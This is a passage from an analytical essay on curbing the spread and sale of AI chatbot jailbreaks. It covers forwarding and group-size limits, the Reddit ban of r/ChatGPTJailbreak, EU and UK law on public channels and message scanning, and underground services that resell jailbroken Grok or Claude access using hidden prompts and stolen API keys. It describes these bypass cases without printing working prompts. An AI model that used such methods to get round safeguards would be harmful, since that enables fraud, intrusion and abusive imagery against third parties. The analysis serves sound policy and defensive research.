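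de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the effect of this limit. They joined 6,470 political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through invite links and recorded who belonged to which. They then modelled a message like an infection. It starts with one random user, and everyone in a group that receives it is exposed. Each exposed person has some chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups depending on the rule being tested.

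The limit of five slowed the spread by a factor of ten according to one part of the paper and up to a hundred according to another, but it did not stop a message that people were eager to pass on. When the researchers added realistic delays between forwards, such a message still reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes in one version of the model. In Brazil it reached about half of the users within two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

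These are simulations of political groups that strangers could join, so they don't show what happened when WhatsApp changed the real limit, or how fast messages travel between friends. The researchers also tracked images, which usually circulate unaltered and are easier to follow than text.

Slowing the spread of a jailbreak helps more than slowing the spread of a rumour, because the provider can fix the weakness in the meantime. If jailbreaks for the leading models usually stop working within about a week, and a limit made one take two weeks to spread instead of two days, most people would receive the prompt after it had stopped working. Delay doesn't help against jailbreaks for open-weight models.

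Forwarding limits are also easier to evade with a jailbreak than with a video or a voice message, because a jailbreak is usually text that a user can paste into a new message. Someone who posts it in a large Discord server reaches all of its members without forwarding anything. WhatsApp groups held at most 256 people at the time of the study, and the researchers point out that this cap also kept any one group from becoming a giant hub. Limits on group size might therefore slow the spread of jailbreaks more than limits on forwarding, but they would also inconvenience many people who have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

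### Why the results carry over only in part

The studies of Reddit bans counted hateful or extreme posts because such posts do harm where they appear, so when a ban reduces them, fewer people read abuse. A jailbreak does harm when someone uses it on ChatGPT or Gemini, and the number of jailbreak posts may have little to do with how often that happens. Reddit could remove 90% of the jailbreaks on its site with almost no effect on misuse if the rest were easy to find and still worked.

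Abusive posters also usually want an audience, so losing it removes much of their reason to post. But someone who wants a jailbreak needs only one working copy and can use it alone. A ban that cuts a community from 18,000 active people to 2,000 clearly weakens it as a movement, but 2,000 people are more than enough to keep a collection of prompts up to date and share it with anyone who asks.

But jailbreakers may depend on a community more than these comparisons suggest because, unlike slurs, jailbreak prompts stop working and have to be replaced. Casual users who lost the subreddit might not have looked for another source of prompts. If so, the ban's effect on them could have grown over the following months as their saved prompts failed.

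Reddit apparently banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak without warning, which may also have helped. r/The_Donald's moderators created a backup website in 2019 after Reddit quarantined the forum, and they advertised it at the top of the subreddit for months. r/Incels had a former core member ready to build a site, and its users organized the move on Discord. r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members had no agreed destination, so they probably scattered more widely, which makes it harder to rebuild a community of the same size and to find out what became of the old one.

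Providers also lost a public place to watch for new jailbreaks when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Gasmi and colleagues argue that Discord's live chat and light moderation let people refine attacks faster, so providers may now see new jailbreaks later and in a more finished form.

### How much misuse a ban could prevent

A simple formula can show which of these considerations matters most:

Prevented share = p × r × (1 − s)

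The prevented share is the proportion of would-be users of a technique who never get it because of moderation. Among these would-be users, p is the share who would first have met the technique in public, and r is the share of those encounters that moderators prevent by removing the material in time. Among the people whose encounters were prevented, s is the share who then get the technique another way, such as from a friend, from another website or by working it out alone. Someone who gets a jailbreak only after it has stopped working doesn't count towards s.

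All the inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for jailbreaks.

| p: would first meet it in public | r: removed in time | s: get it another way | Prevented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 7% |

In the first row, 60% of would-be users would have come across the technique in public, and moderators prevent 80% of those encounters, or 48% of all would-be users. Half of that 48% find the technique elsewhere, so moderation stops 24% of all would-be users. If 90% found it elsewhere, moderation would stop only about 5%.

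When s is high, better moderation of public posts hardly helps. With s at 0.9, removing every public post in time raises the prevented share from about 5% to 6%. Lowering s to 0.8 doubles the share from about 5% to 10%, even if moderators still miss a fifth of the encounters. Banning copycat forums and removing invite links make substitutes harder to find, so they could be more useful than deleting jailbreak posts a little faster.

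The value of p is unknown, because counts of where jailbreaks appear, such as the 42.9% that Gasmi and colleagues found for Discord, don't show where users first encounter them.

r should be estimated separately for closing one subreddit and for moderating all public channels. r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 16% of the jailbreaks in the 2023 collection. If it had also accounted for 16% of public encounters when Reddit banned it, r would be 0.16, and the ban would have prevented about 5% even with the more hopeful value of 0.5 for s. The subreddit was much larger by 2025, so 16% may be too low, but the ban came too late for everyone who had already learned something there.

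The earlier bans offer only a crude guide to s. About 48% as many people posted on r/The_Donald's website as had posted on the subreddit, and for r/Incels the figure was 13%. Using these as values of s, with p and r as in the first row, gives prevented shares of 25% and 42%. Both shares are surely too optimistic, because the 48% and 13% count only people who joined one particular website and posted there, while a would-be jailbreaker only has to read a prompt, on any of dozens of sites or in a message from a friend.

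The value of s must also vary with the request. It was probably close to 1 for the bikini pictures, since WIRED's reporters made them with plain requests. It should be much lower for output that takes a skilled tester hours to obtain, provided that the few people with a working technique keep it to themselves. If the people who do most of the harm are also the ones who keep looking, the share of harm prevented will be smaller than the share of users stopped.

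The providers are best placed to test some of these guesses with data. They could take prompts that had circulated mainly on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, count how many accounts used them for the first time in the weeks before and after 18 December 2025, and compare the change with that for similar prompts posted elsewhere. If first-time use fell only for the subreddit's prompts, that would be good evidence that the ban had kept jailbreaks from new users. No provider appears to have published such a count.

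## What law and platform rules count as public

Reddit didn't need a court order to close r/ChatGPTJailbreak, because a company can decide what it hosts. The law matters more for groups and messages that outsiders can't read. Whether a channel is legally public affects what a regulator can demand of the company that runs it, and sometimes whether the company may search users' messages.

Users and lawmakers often differ on which channels are public. Many Discord servers and Telegram groups that feel private to their members probably count as public in the EU, though this isn't settled. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), an international policy body, found that definitions of "public" and "private" remain ambiguous across jurisdictions.

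### The EU test

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content, has applied in full since February 2024. Its heavier duties fall on "online platforms", which store what users post and disseminate it to the public. These platforms must, for example, prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content.

Article 3(k) in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines dissemination to the public as making information available, at the request of the user who provided it, to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". A post is therefore public if anyone could read it, even if only three people have.

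Recital 14, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the law, covers private messaging. According to Prighter's *Recital 14*, email and private messaging services are not online platforms, because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients. When people must register or join a group, their posts there are public only if newcomers are admitted automatically, "without a human decision or selection of whom to grant access".

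A single app can therefore be partly public and partly private. The European Commission put WhatsApp in the Act's most demanding category, for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, but only because of Channels, its feature for broadcasting to a wide audience (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* confirms that ordinary WhatsApp messages stay outside the Act. Telegram isn't in that category, and Belgium's regulator supervises it. When a member of the European Parliament asked about Telegram's groups, Virkkunen replied for the Commission that the different kinds have to be assessed under the Act's definitions, which left their status open (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, 2025).

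### A subreddit, a Discord server and a Telegram group

An open subreddit is clearly public because anyone can read it. A Discord server with an open invite link is harder to classify. Anyone who clicks the link can join without a person approving them, so the server seems to meet the test for automatic admission. But someone created the link, and lawyers disagree about whether that counts as choosing the audience.

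*Group Chats, Public Platforms?* (Tona, Beckers and van de Geer, 2025), a paper for the Dutch regulator, sets out two readings of when a group chat is public. On the strict reading, an administrator who creates a link controls admission, and the group stays private even if someone posts the link in public. Supporters of this reading want to protect confidential communication, and they argue that a company's duties should depend on how it designed the service because it can't control what users do with their links. On the flexible reading, a group is public if almost anyone can get in.

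| Channel | How people get in | Strict reading | Flexible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open subreddit | No admission needed | Public | Public |
| Discord server with a publicly posted invite link | Automatically, by clicking the link | Private | Public |
| Closed Telegram group | An administrator approves each member | Private | Private, if the approval is a real check |

Tona and colleagues did not classify Reddit or Discord, so the first two rows are based on their reasoning about open Facebook groups and Telegram groups with public invite links.

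The flexible reading fits the recital's wording better, at least for open links, because no human selects the people who use them. Tona and colleagues also prefer it. They point out that EU copyright law already treats some semi-closed groups as public, and that the strict reading could exempt a Telegram group with hundreds of thousands of members while covering a forum with a few hundred. But they call the matter unsettled and think a court or new legislation may be needed to resolve it.

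Most semi-private channels would count as public under the flexible reading, almost certainly including the six Discord servers that Shen and colleagues called private. A server whose link has only been shared between friends is more doubtful, because anyone with the link can join but few people have it.

A closed Telegram group is private on both readings if its administrator actually chooses the members. But in many large groups, newcomers only have to press a confirmation button or answer a basic question. Tona and colleagues suggest that such approval may not be enough to make a group private.

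To count as an online platform, the company must also store the messages in a lasting way. Telegram keeps the contents of large groups on its servers, where members can read them later. WhatsApp stores group messages only until it has delivered them, so Tona and colleagues conclude that even a WhatsApp group with a widely shared link falls outside the definition.

A company can delete a private group whatever the group's status under the Act. Telegram, for example, can do so after a member reports the group. The group's status affects how much the law requires Telegram to do.

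### Britain's Online Safety Act

British law covers many private messages as well as public posts, but it limits what Ofcom can require companies to do about the private ones. Section 232 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lists factors that Ofcom must consider when deciding whether users communicated something publicly or privately. They include how many people can access the content, what restricts their access and how easily they can forward it, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Published Ofcom guidance on content communicated "publicly" and "privately"*.

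The British test has no single deciding factor like automatic admission in the EU. A Telegram group of 50,000 people, each approved by the administrator, could be private under EU law but public in Britain because of its size. A group chat of eight friends would normally be private in both. Ofcom's *Guidance on content communicated publicly and privately under the Online Safety Act* says companies have to make the first assessment themselves when they adopt a safety measure that applies only to public content.

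The distinction matters most for "proactive technology", software that searches for prohibited content without waiting for a complaint. Ofcom's codes of practice can't recommend that companies run such software on private messages. Ofcom can also order companies to search for terrorism content only in public communication. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which Ofcom can order a company to look for in private messages too.

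### The dispute over scanning private messages

EU privacy rules generally stop messaging companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption lets them look for child sexual abuse material. The exemption lapsed in April 2026. In July, more members of the European Parliament voted against restoring it than for it, but opponents fell short of the 361 votes needed to block it, Sims reports in *The EU just revived a law*. The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. Scanning is voluntary, and the exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those on WhatsApp. Companies may report a suspected case to the authorities only after a person has checked it (Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*).

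Negotiators are trying to agree on permanent rules, which opponents call "Chat Control". According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new images and grooming (an adult's approaches to a child for sexual abuse). The Parliament wanted searches to cover only known images, target specific users and require advance approval.

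The case for scanning is strongest for known images. Software compares each picture with a database of confirmed abuse images and flags matches, so it doesn't have to judge what an unfamiliar picture shows. Sharing a picture of a child's abuse harms that child again, and the people exchanging it are very unlikely to report each other. If the company can't scan the chat, often nobody outside it will know. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, argues that the matching technology is effective and protects privacy. In early December it told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators quickly agreed on a law (O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

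Encryption makes messages harder to check. A company that can't read messages on its servers could only check them on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters of this "client-side scanning" can argue that without it, a company could make abuse on its service undetectable by turning on encryption.

The best arguments against scanning are that it makes errors and that the software could be put to other uses. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries warned in an open letter that current tools are not reliable enough and could expose the private data of millions of innocent people. The letter, which appears in the German article *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, also warns that client-side scanning would undermine encryption and open the way to abuse. Once every phone has software that checks messages against a list, a government could demand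 additions to the list. The messaging app Signal would leave the EU rather than install such software, according to Jurnalul's *Chat Control*.

Even a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every billion messages contain a new abuse image, and that software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other messages. It would find 900 real cases and raise about a million false alarms. Human review would keep most innocent senders from being reported to the police, but a stranger would have to look at their private messages first.

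Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* cites a study for the European Parliament that found existing tools accurate for known images but not reliable enough for new ones. That supports matching known images on unencrypted services, but the objection to putting scanners on people's phones would apply even if the scanners never made a mistake. The EU's data protection authorities raised a broader objection, warning that general access to people's communications could violate the essence of the right to privacy (Mondaq's *Chat Control*).

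Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules, but that agreement looked less secure after a leak on 1 December. The leak showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association said this could allow client-side scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

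The outcome will make little difference to jailbreaks. The exemption covers child sexual abuse, so a messaging company couldn't rely on it to search private messages for ChatGPT jailbreaks. Matching would also work poorly on text that people constantly reword, and it would miss new AI-made abuse images that aren't in any database yet. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that currently scan voluntarily, but not Discord or Telegram.

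### Lawful instructions and platform terms

Text that explains how to jailbreak a chatbot is usually lawful speech. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Online Safety Act makes it illegal, and both laws' removal duties mainly cover material that is illegal for some other reason. A post could be illegal if, for example, its author meant to help someone commit fraud. PiunikaWeb calls jailbreaking a legal gray area, which is fair for some uses of a jailbreak, but breaking OpenAI's terms is not necessarily illegal.

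A trusted flagger therefore can't do much about an ordinary jailbreak prompt, even on an open subreddit. Whether the post stays up depends mostly on the platform's own terms. Those terms can also apply in private groups if the company learns what is happening there.

X's new terms, effective 15 January 2026, prohibit attempts to get around the platform's controls through "jailbreaking" or through prompt engineering or injection. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* found no such wording in the comparable part of the 2024 terms. X's announcement, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), referred only to "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and told users that they were responsible for their prompts and the outputs. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, spotted the more specific wording in the terms.

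X's new clause clearly covers jailbreaking Grok on X. Whether it covers posting a jailbreak for Claude or Gemini there is less clear, because doing so doesn't bypass any of X's controls. X might still remove such a post under another rule. The clause also wouldn't have applied to most of the people who had used Grok to undress women in images in the preceding weeks, since they hadn't needed a jailbreak.

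Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak under Rule 8, a general rule against interference. General rules let a company act against something new, but users find it hard to predict what it will remove. The moderators of a forum that discusses jailbreaks as a research subject can't easily tell from Rule 8 whether the forum is at risk of a ban. PiunikaWeb reported in December 2025 that GitHub was taking down repositories of jailbreak material, but gave no figures.

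### The British offence on abuse manuals

Instructions are generally lawful, with the main exception being guidance on sexually abusing children. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess any item containing such guidance, known as a "paedophile manual". But the offence excluded advice on making pseudo-photographs, which are computer-made images that look like photographs, so it did not cover most guides to making abuse images with AI. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the IWF found one such guide in March 2023, for a mainstream image generator, and offenders had shared it widely on dark web forums.

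Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap by adding the words "or creating CSA images" (CSA means child sexual abuse) to the offence. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official text still marked both sections as not in force in late August. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that a second group of provisions started on 29 June and that many of the new offences still needed regulations to bring them into force. Making, possessing or sharing the images themselves is already illegal.

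The offence is possession, so it applies whether someone got the guide from a public website, a Discord server or a friend. In the Scottish version, an "item" is anything in which information is recorded, which would include a saved message or a screenshot. A person who received a guide without asking for it, and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, has a defence. A company that stores a guide for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the material was and removes it promptly once it finds out. That gives a platform a strong reason to act on a report from inside a closed group.

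The new wording doesn't mention jailbreaks. A prompt that someone shares as a way to make an image generator produce child abuse images would probably count as advice or guidance. A general-purpose jailbreak that could also be used for this probably wouldn't, though no court has decided yet. The offence doesn't cover guides to making sexual images of adults, such as the images of women that the Telegram image group made.

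The Act also makes it a crime to run or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years. This provision could apply to the administrator of a closed group, but it was not in force in late August either.

The police still have to find the guide. Another part of the Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone for a scan if they reasonably suspect it holds abuse material. The scan recognises only material already in a police database of abuse images, so it would not detect a newly written text guide.

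## The sale of jailbreaks and of jailbroken access

Someone who can't devise a jailbreak, and knows nobody who can, may still be able to buy one. Some sellers offer the text of a jailbreak. Others sell access through a website or program that adds a hidden jailbreak to the customer's request and returns the answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so the customer needs no jailbreaking skill.

People also sell ordinary access to the models. Software connects to a commercial model using an API key, a code that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who holds the key can send requests at that account's expense, so people steal keys and resell them. ReliaQuest, a security firm that follows criminal forums, describes a broad market in jailbreak prompts, discounted premium accounts and subscriptions to "dark" chatbots. It found that criminals were more interested in manipulating mainstream models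 than in building their own.

Selling access to a jailbroken model normally keeps the prompt hidden from the customer, who could otherwise post it for free the next day and leave others little reason to pay. Customers have to keep paying for access, while the seller replaces each jailbreak that the AI company blocks. Working jailbreaks for the leading models now often last only days, so these replacements may be most of what customers are paying for.

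### The first services, in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 25 advertisements for 14 malicious AI services, from 11 sellers. The first appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 over July and August. Prices ran from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. Services that relied on a jailbreak prompt were often among the cheaper ones, and two of them cost ten "bytes", the Hack Forums token.

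The researchers tried to buy the services, but some of the purchases failed. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing, and the seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious and refused to sell. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. These payments are good evidence of demand but not of harm, because other buyers also complained of paying and getting nothing. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warns that many such products are elaborate scams or pass requests to ChatGPT with jailbreaks that seldom work, because OpenAI keeps blocking them.

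Much more was available in public. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can publish chatbots built on other companies' models. The 73 on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, or about 774,000 in total, while a sample of 100 popular chatbots of other kinds averaged 3,846. These public chatbots probably reached far more people than WormGPT did, though many of the uses may have been harmless. The researchers called a chatbot malicious if it gave them working malicious code, a readable phishing email or a working scam page, regardless of how other people used it.

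By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked, but a count of advertisements would not have shown this, because 24 of the 25 were still up. Three services had stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models on 4 January, apparently without targeting those services. The other two had stopped when their websites shut down.

The researchers also reported the 198 chatbots to the two websites. Poe asked for the names, and 87 of its 125 chatbots remained available. FlowGPT never replied, and 63 of its 73 remained. It isn't clear whether the reports caused any of the removals. Deleting a chatbot from one's own website is one of the easiest kinds of moderation, so these results suggest that the companies' reluctance to act was a bigger obstacle than any secrecy by the chatbots' makers.

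Product names often outlast the products. WormGPT's seller announced its closure, citing media pressure, but The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* shows a "WormGPT" for sale on the dark web in 2025. Rapid7, another security firm, calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy, although Lin and colleagues paid for it in 2023 and received nothing. Rapid7 says FraudGPT is now a simple layer on top of jailbroken commercial models, and that most buyers use it for routine fraud, such as phishing messages and scam scripts, rather than complex malware.

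### From a free tutorial to a product

The seller known as Trim turned a jailbreak technique into a product in about three months. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim opened an account on a Russian-language cybercrime forum in March 2026 and posted a free tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, gives the date as 13 March, but Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the same research, gives 31 March. The later date fits better with Maor's remark that the product followed "nearly three months later".

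Trim told readers that the tutorial was meant to earn their trust, since a newcomer who only advertised would look like a spammer. The tutorial also pointed them to a Telegram reseller who sold Claude API keys for $4. Another forum member posted a detailed technical reply confirming that the methods worked.

Trim posted again on 21 June, advertising AI Pentest Checker, a tool that searches websites for security weaknesses. According to the advertisement, it combines Claude Opus 4.8 with another AI model and 14 conventional scanning programs, and can test a site and write a report in under ten minutes. Customers would not have to read the tutorial or find a key. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers, invited partners to help make money from the tool and linked to a public gallery of its scans.

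Maor calls the tool "commercially deployed", but neither account gives a price for it or mentions a paying customer. The claim about its speed comes from Trim, and the 14 scanning programs would find some weaknesses without a jailbroken model. So the case shows how cheaply someone can bring such a tool to market, but not how much damage the tool has done. The $4 was the price of a key and did not include the computing that Trim used. If the key was stolen, its owner would have paid for that computing.

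The forum's members could have copied the tutorial the day it appeared, so a moderator who removed it in April would have been too late to keep the methods from them. Removing it could still have deprived Trim of the reputation that the June advertisement relied on.

### Kriminal.ai

Kriminal.ai sells jailbroken access on a website that anyone can find through Google. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, describes a login button, a public price list and a cryptocurrency checkout. Customers can use a limited free plan, subscribe for $12.99 to $99 a month, or pay ten cents a message. Some services have their own prices, such as 55 to 90 cents for a dossier on a person or company compiled from open sources.

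The Kriminal chatbot runs on other companies' models, although its operators told readers of a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, found the suppliers listed by name in the site's code, next to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Kriminal mostly uses Grok. When the researchers asked the chatbot what model it was, it answered Grok 4. The code lists versions of Grok 3, but the same company makes both.

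Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the evidence on Claude is weaker. The service's code lists Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message but doesn't show how the operators got access to it, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that the service uses Claude.

The researchers also got the chatbot to reveal the jailbreak that the operators add to every request. A customer could presumably have done the same and then used the jailbreak without paying Kriminal, so selling access gives a technique only limited protection from copying. Lin and colleagues had similarly recovered the hidden prompts of 54 public chatbots in 2023.

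Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, those messages would have cost $1,840 in total, though subscribers may have paid for many messages they never sent. Sellers have reason to exaggerate such figures, so the real ones may be lower. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in its market. If that is right, the market for websites of this kind was still small in the summer of 2026.

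ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because its hosting, payments, web search and AI models come from about a dozen legitimate companies, and each sees only its own part. Someone would have to report it to each company separately. But some of these companies matter more than others. Google could drop the site from its search results, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, could cut off the model Kriminal relies on most. SpaceXAI's rules prohibit both jailbreaking and reselling Grok's output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). As of 19 August, the company had not said publicly whether it had acted.

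Closing the account might only interrupt the service, because the operators already send some requests to other models and could open a new account with SpaceXAI. In February 2025, a seller using the name "keanu" offered a tool on BreachForums that appeared to be built on Grok in much the same way, The Record reported.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft did more than close accounts when it found people selling jailbroken access to its own service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools to bypass the safeguards on AI image generators. Others adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels and with detailed instructions. The users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

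Microsoft noticed the group in July 2024, when someone used a customer's stolen API key to make such images. Staff revoked the key, but then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board. The customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform, where members of the group collected them. Another tool hid the activity by routing it through a separate computer. The sellers therefore did not need to pay for the model, and the requests seemed to come from legitimate Microsoft customers.

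In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and unsealed the case in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Members of the group began speculating about who the defendants were. Some published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame each other. One email named a Discord server and a website where keys were sold, and described a service with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft has published the email but has not confirmed its claims.

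These tips helped Microsoft name four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, on 27 February 2025. The company also alleges that two more people helped build the tools and that ten others used them. It has blocked the techniques the group used and helped affected customers secure their accounts.

Microsoft presents the case as both a disruption and a deterrent. The quarrels among members are decent evidence of disruption, because people who sell stolen keys together have to trust each other. The evidence of deterrence is weaker, since Microsoft doesn't say in either of its accounts how many stolen keys or abusive images it found after the seizure, and in May 2025 it was still watching the network for further defendants. Such a lawsuit also takes months of work by a company with a large legal department, so companies are unlikely to sue routinely over the sale of $13 subscriptions.

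### Telegram's part in the trade

Open Measures, a company that sells monitoring data, describes a division of labour that runs from discovery on 4chan to sale on Telegram. Its researcher told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into a "cross-platform ecosystem". The company monitors many platforms and benefits if customers believe they need to watch all of them, so its description is worth checking against other evidence.

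The part about Telegram has the strongest support. Flashpoint counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services there in October 2026, more than double the September figure. It found 27,448 on the messaging app Signal, 10,339 on Reddit, and fewer than 6,000 each on Discord and 4chan. Telegram had more than 99% of the total. Like Flashpoint's overall count, these figures include repeated advertisements and cover much more than jailbreaks. Flashpoint may also collect more thoroughly from Telegram than from elsewhere, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

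ZeroFox reports that in June 2026 a member of the criminal forum Exploit said people were selling cheap jailbreak prompts through Telegram channels and automated accounts. On 8 June a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, but didn't name a price. ZeroFox found no offer on Telegram for Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sellers also compete with people who give prompts away to impress others. On 10 June, a day after the two models were released, someone on another forum gave away a supposedly complete jailbreak for Fable 5, with explanations.

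The individual cases only loosely fit this division of labour. Trim recommended a key seller on Telegram but taught and advertised on a forum. Kriminal has its own website, and the email about Storm-2139 pointed to Discord. Open Measures' description is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but a moderator who watched only Telegram for sales would have missed all three products.

### Resold access in the attacks of autumn 2026

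Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Developers originally built the tools so that organisations could test their own defences. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

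This is the strongest official evidence that resold access contributes to real attacks. But the NCSC's statement doesn't separate attackers who bought access from those who ran an open-weight model themselves, and it doesn't establish that the attackers needed a jailbreak. Someone with a stolen key may want it mainly to avoid paying or identifying themselves to the AI company. A request to test a website for weaknesses can also look similar whether or not the person owns the website, so a model might help an attacker without a jailbreak.

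The number of tools in use also doesn't show how many attacks take place. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 internet hosts. The count doesn't distinguish criminal use from legitimate use by security teams.

The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect for now, and that good basic security could prevent nearly all of it. Closing down resellers would make the attacks more expensive, but an organisation that secures its own systems is protected whichever model the attacker uses and however they got access to it.

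### Why sellers leave public traces

The person on Telegram who wanted others to use Grok only in private groups was trying to keep a technique working. A seller also wants the technique to keep working, but needs strangers to find the offer, believe it and pay for it. Each of these steps leaves something that a company or a court can act on.

| What the seller exposes | Who can act on it | How the seller can recover |
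|---|---|---|
| An advertisement on a forum or Telegram | The forum's moderators, or Telegram | Post it again under another name |
| A website | The hosting company or a court; Google can hide it from search | Open a new site and tell existing customers |
| A demonstration on a site such as Poe | The site | Upload it again |
| A payment page | The payment company | Use another company, or take cryptocurrency directly |
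| The supply of model access | The AI company | Buy or steal another key, or use an open-weight model |

Removing an advertisement probably achieves the least, because the seller can easily post another. A seller's reputation is harder to replace. Buyers in this market have good reason to fear fraud and can't easily test a service before paying, so they look for reviews, free samples and accounts with a history. Trim spent about three months earning trust before offering a product. WormGPT's seller had been registered on Hack Forums since January 2021, although most of the other sellers had registered after February 2023. Closing an established account would destroy a reputation that took time to build and make it harder for buyers to tell a working service from a scam.

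Removal depends on the platform's willingness to act, however. Poe left a demonstration of one paid service, XXXGPT, online from July 2023 to March 2024, although it broke the site's rules. Criminal forum administrators have even less reason to remove a seller their members like. On such platforms, the seller's website, payments and supply of keys are more promising targets, because they usually depend on companies that have something to lose.

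The evidence also overrepresents sellers who are easy to find. Security firms write about Kriminal because it has a website, while a seller who serves 20 regular customers by direct message may never appear in a report. Stevens found jailbreak activity in direct messages as well as in forums and on Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026. But a seller who deals only by direct message gives up most potential customers, particularly beginners who don't know whom to ask.

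Shutting down a seller also has one advantage over deleting a tutorial or closing a forum, which leaves readers with what they have already learned. Most customers of a service like Kriminal have learned nothing they could use without it, so if it disappears, they have to find another seller and risk paying one that sends nothing.

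## The universal jailbreak withheld in July 2026

In July 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator withheld a universal jailbreak so that AI companies could hear about it first. Sellers, by contrast, hide their jailbreaks from customers so that the customers keep paying.

Withholding a jailbreak was unusual for Pliny, who had published them openly for years and whose Discord server has more than 20,000 members. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers who reported new risks. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Pliny posted a jailbreak of the models on X within about a day instead of submitting it privately. A private report might not have achieved much, because OpenAI can't fix downloaded copies of open-weight models.

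On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a technique that supposedly worked on all the leading models, but did not release it. Pliny wanted the companies to know first, and feared that publishing it would lead to further "model bans". There seems to be no public record of which companies Pliny told, whether any of them fixed the weakness, or whether Pliny has since published the technique.

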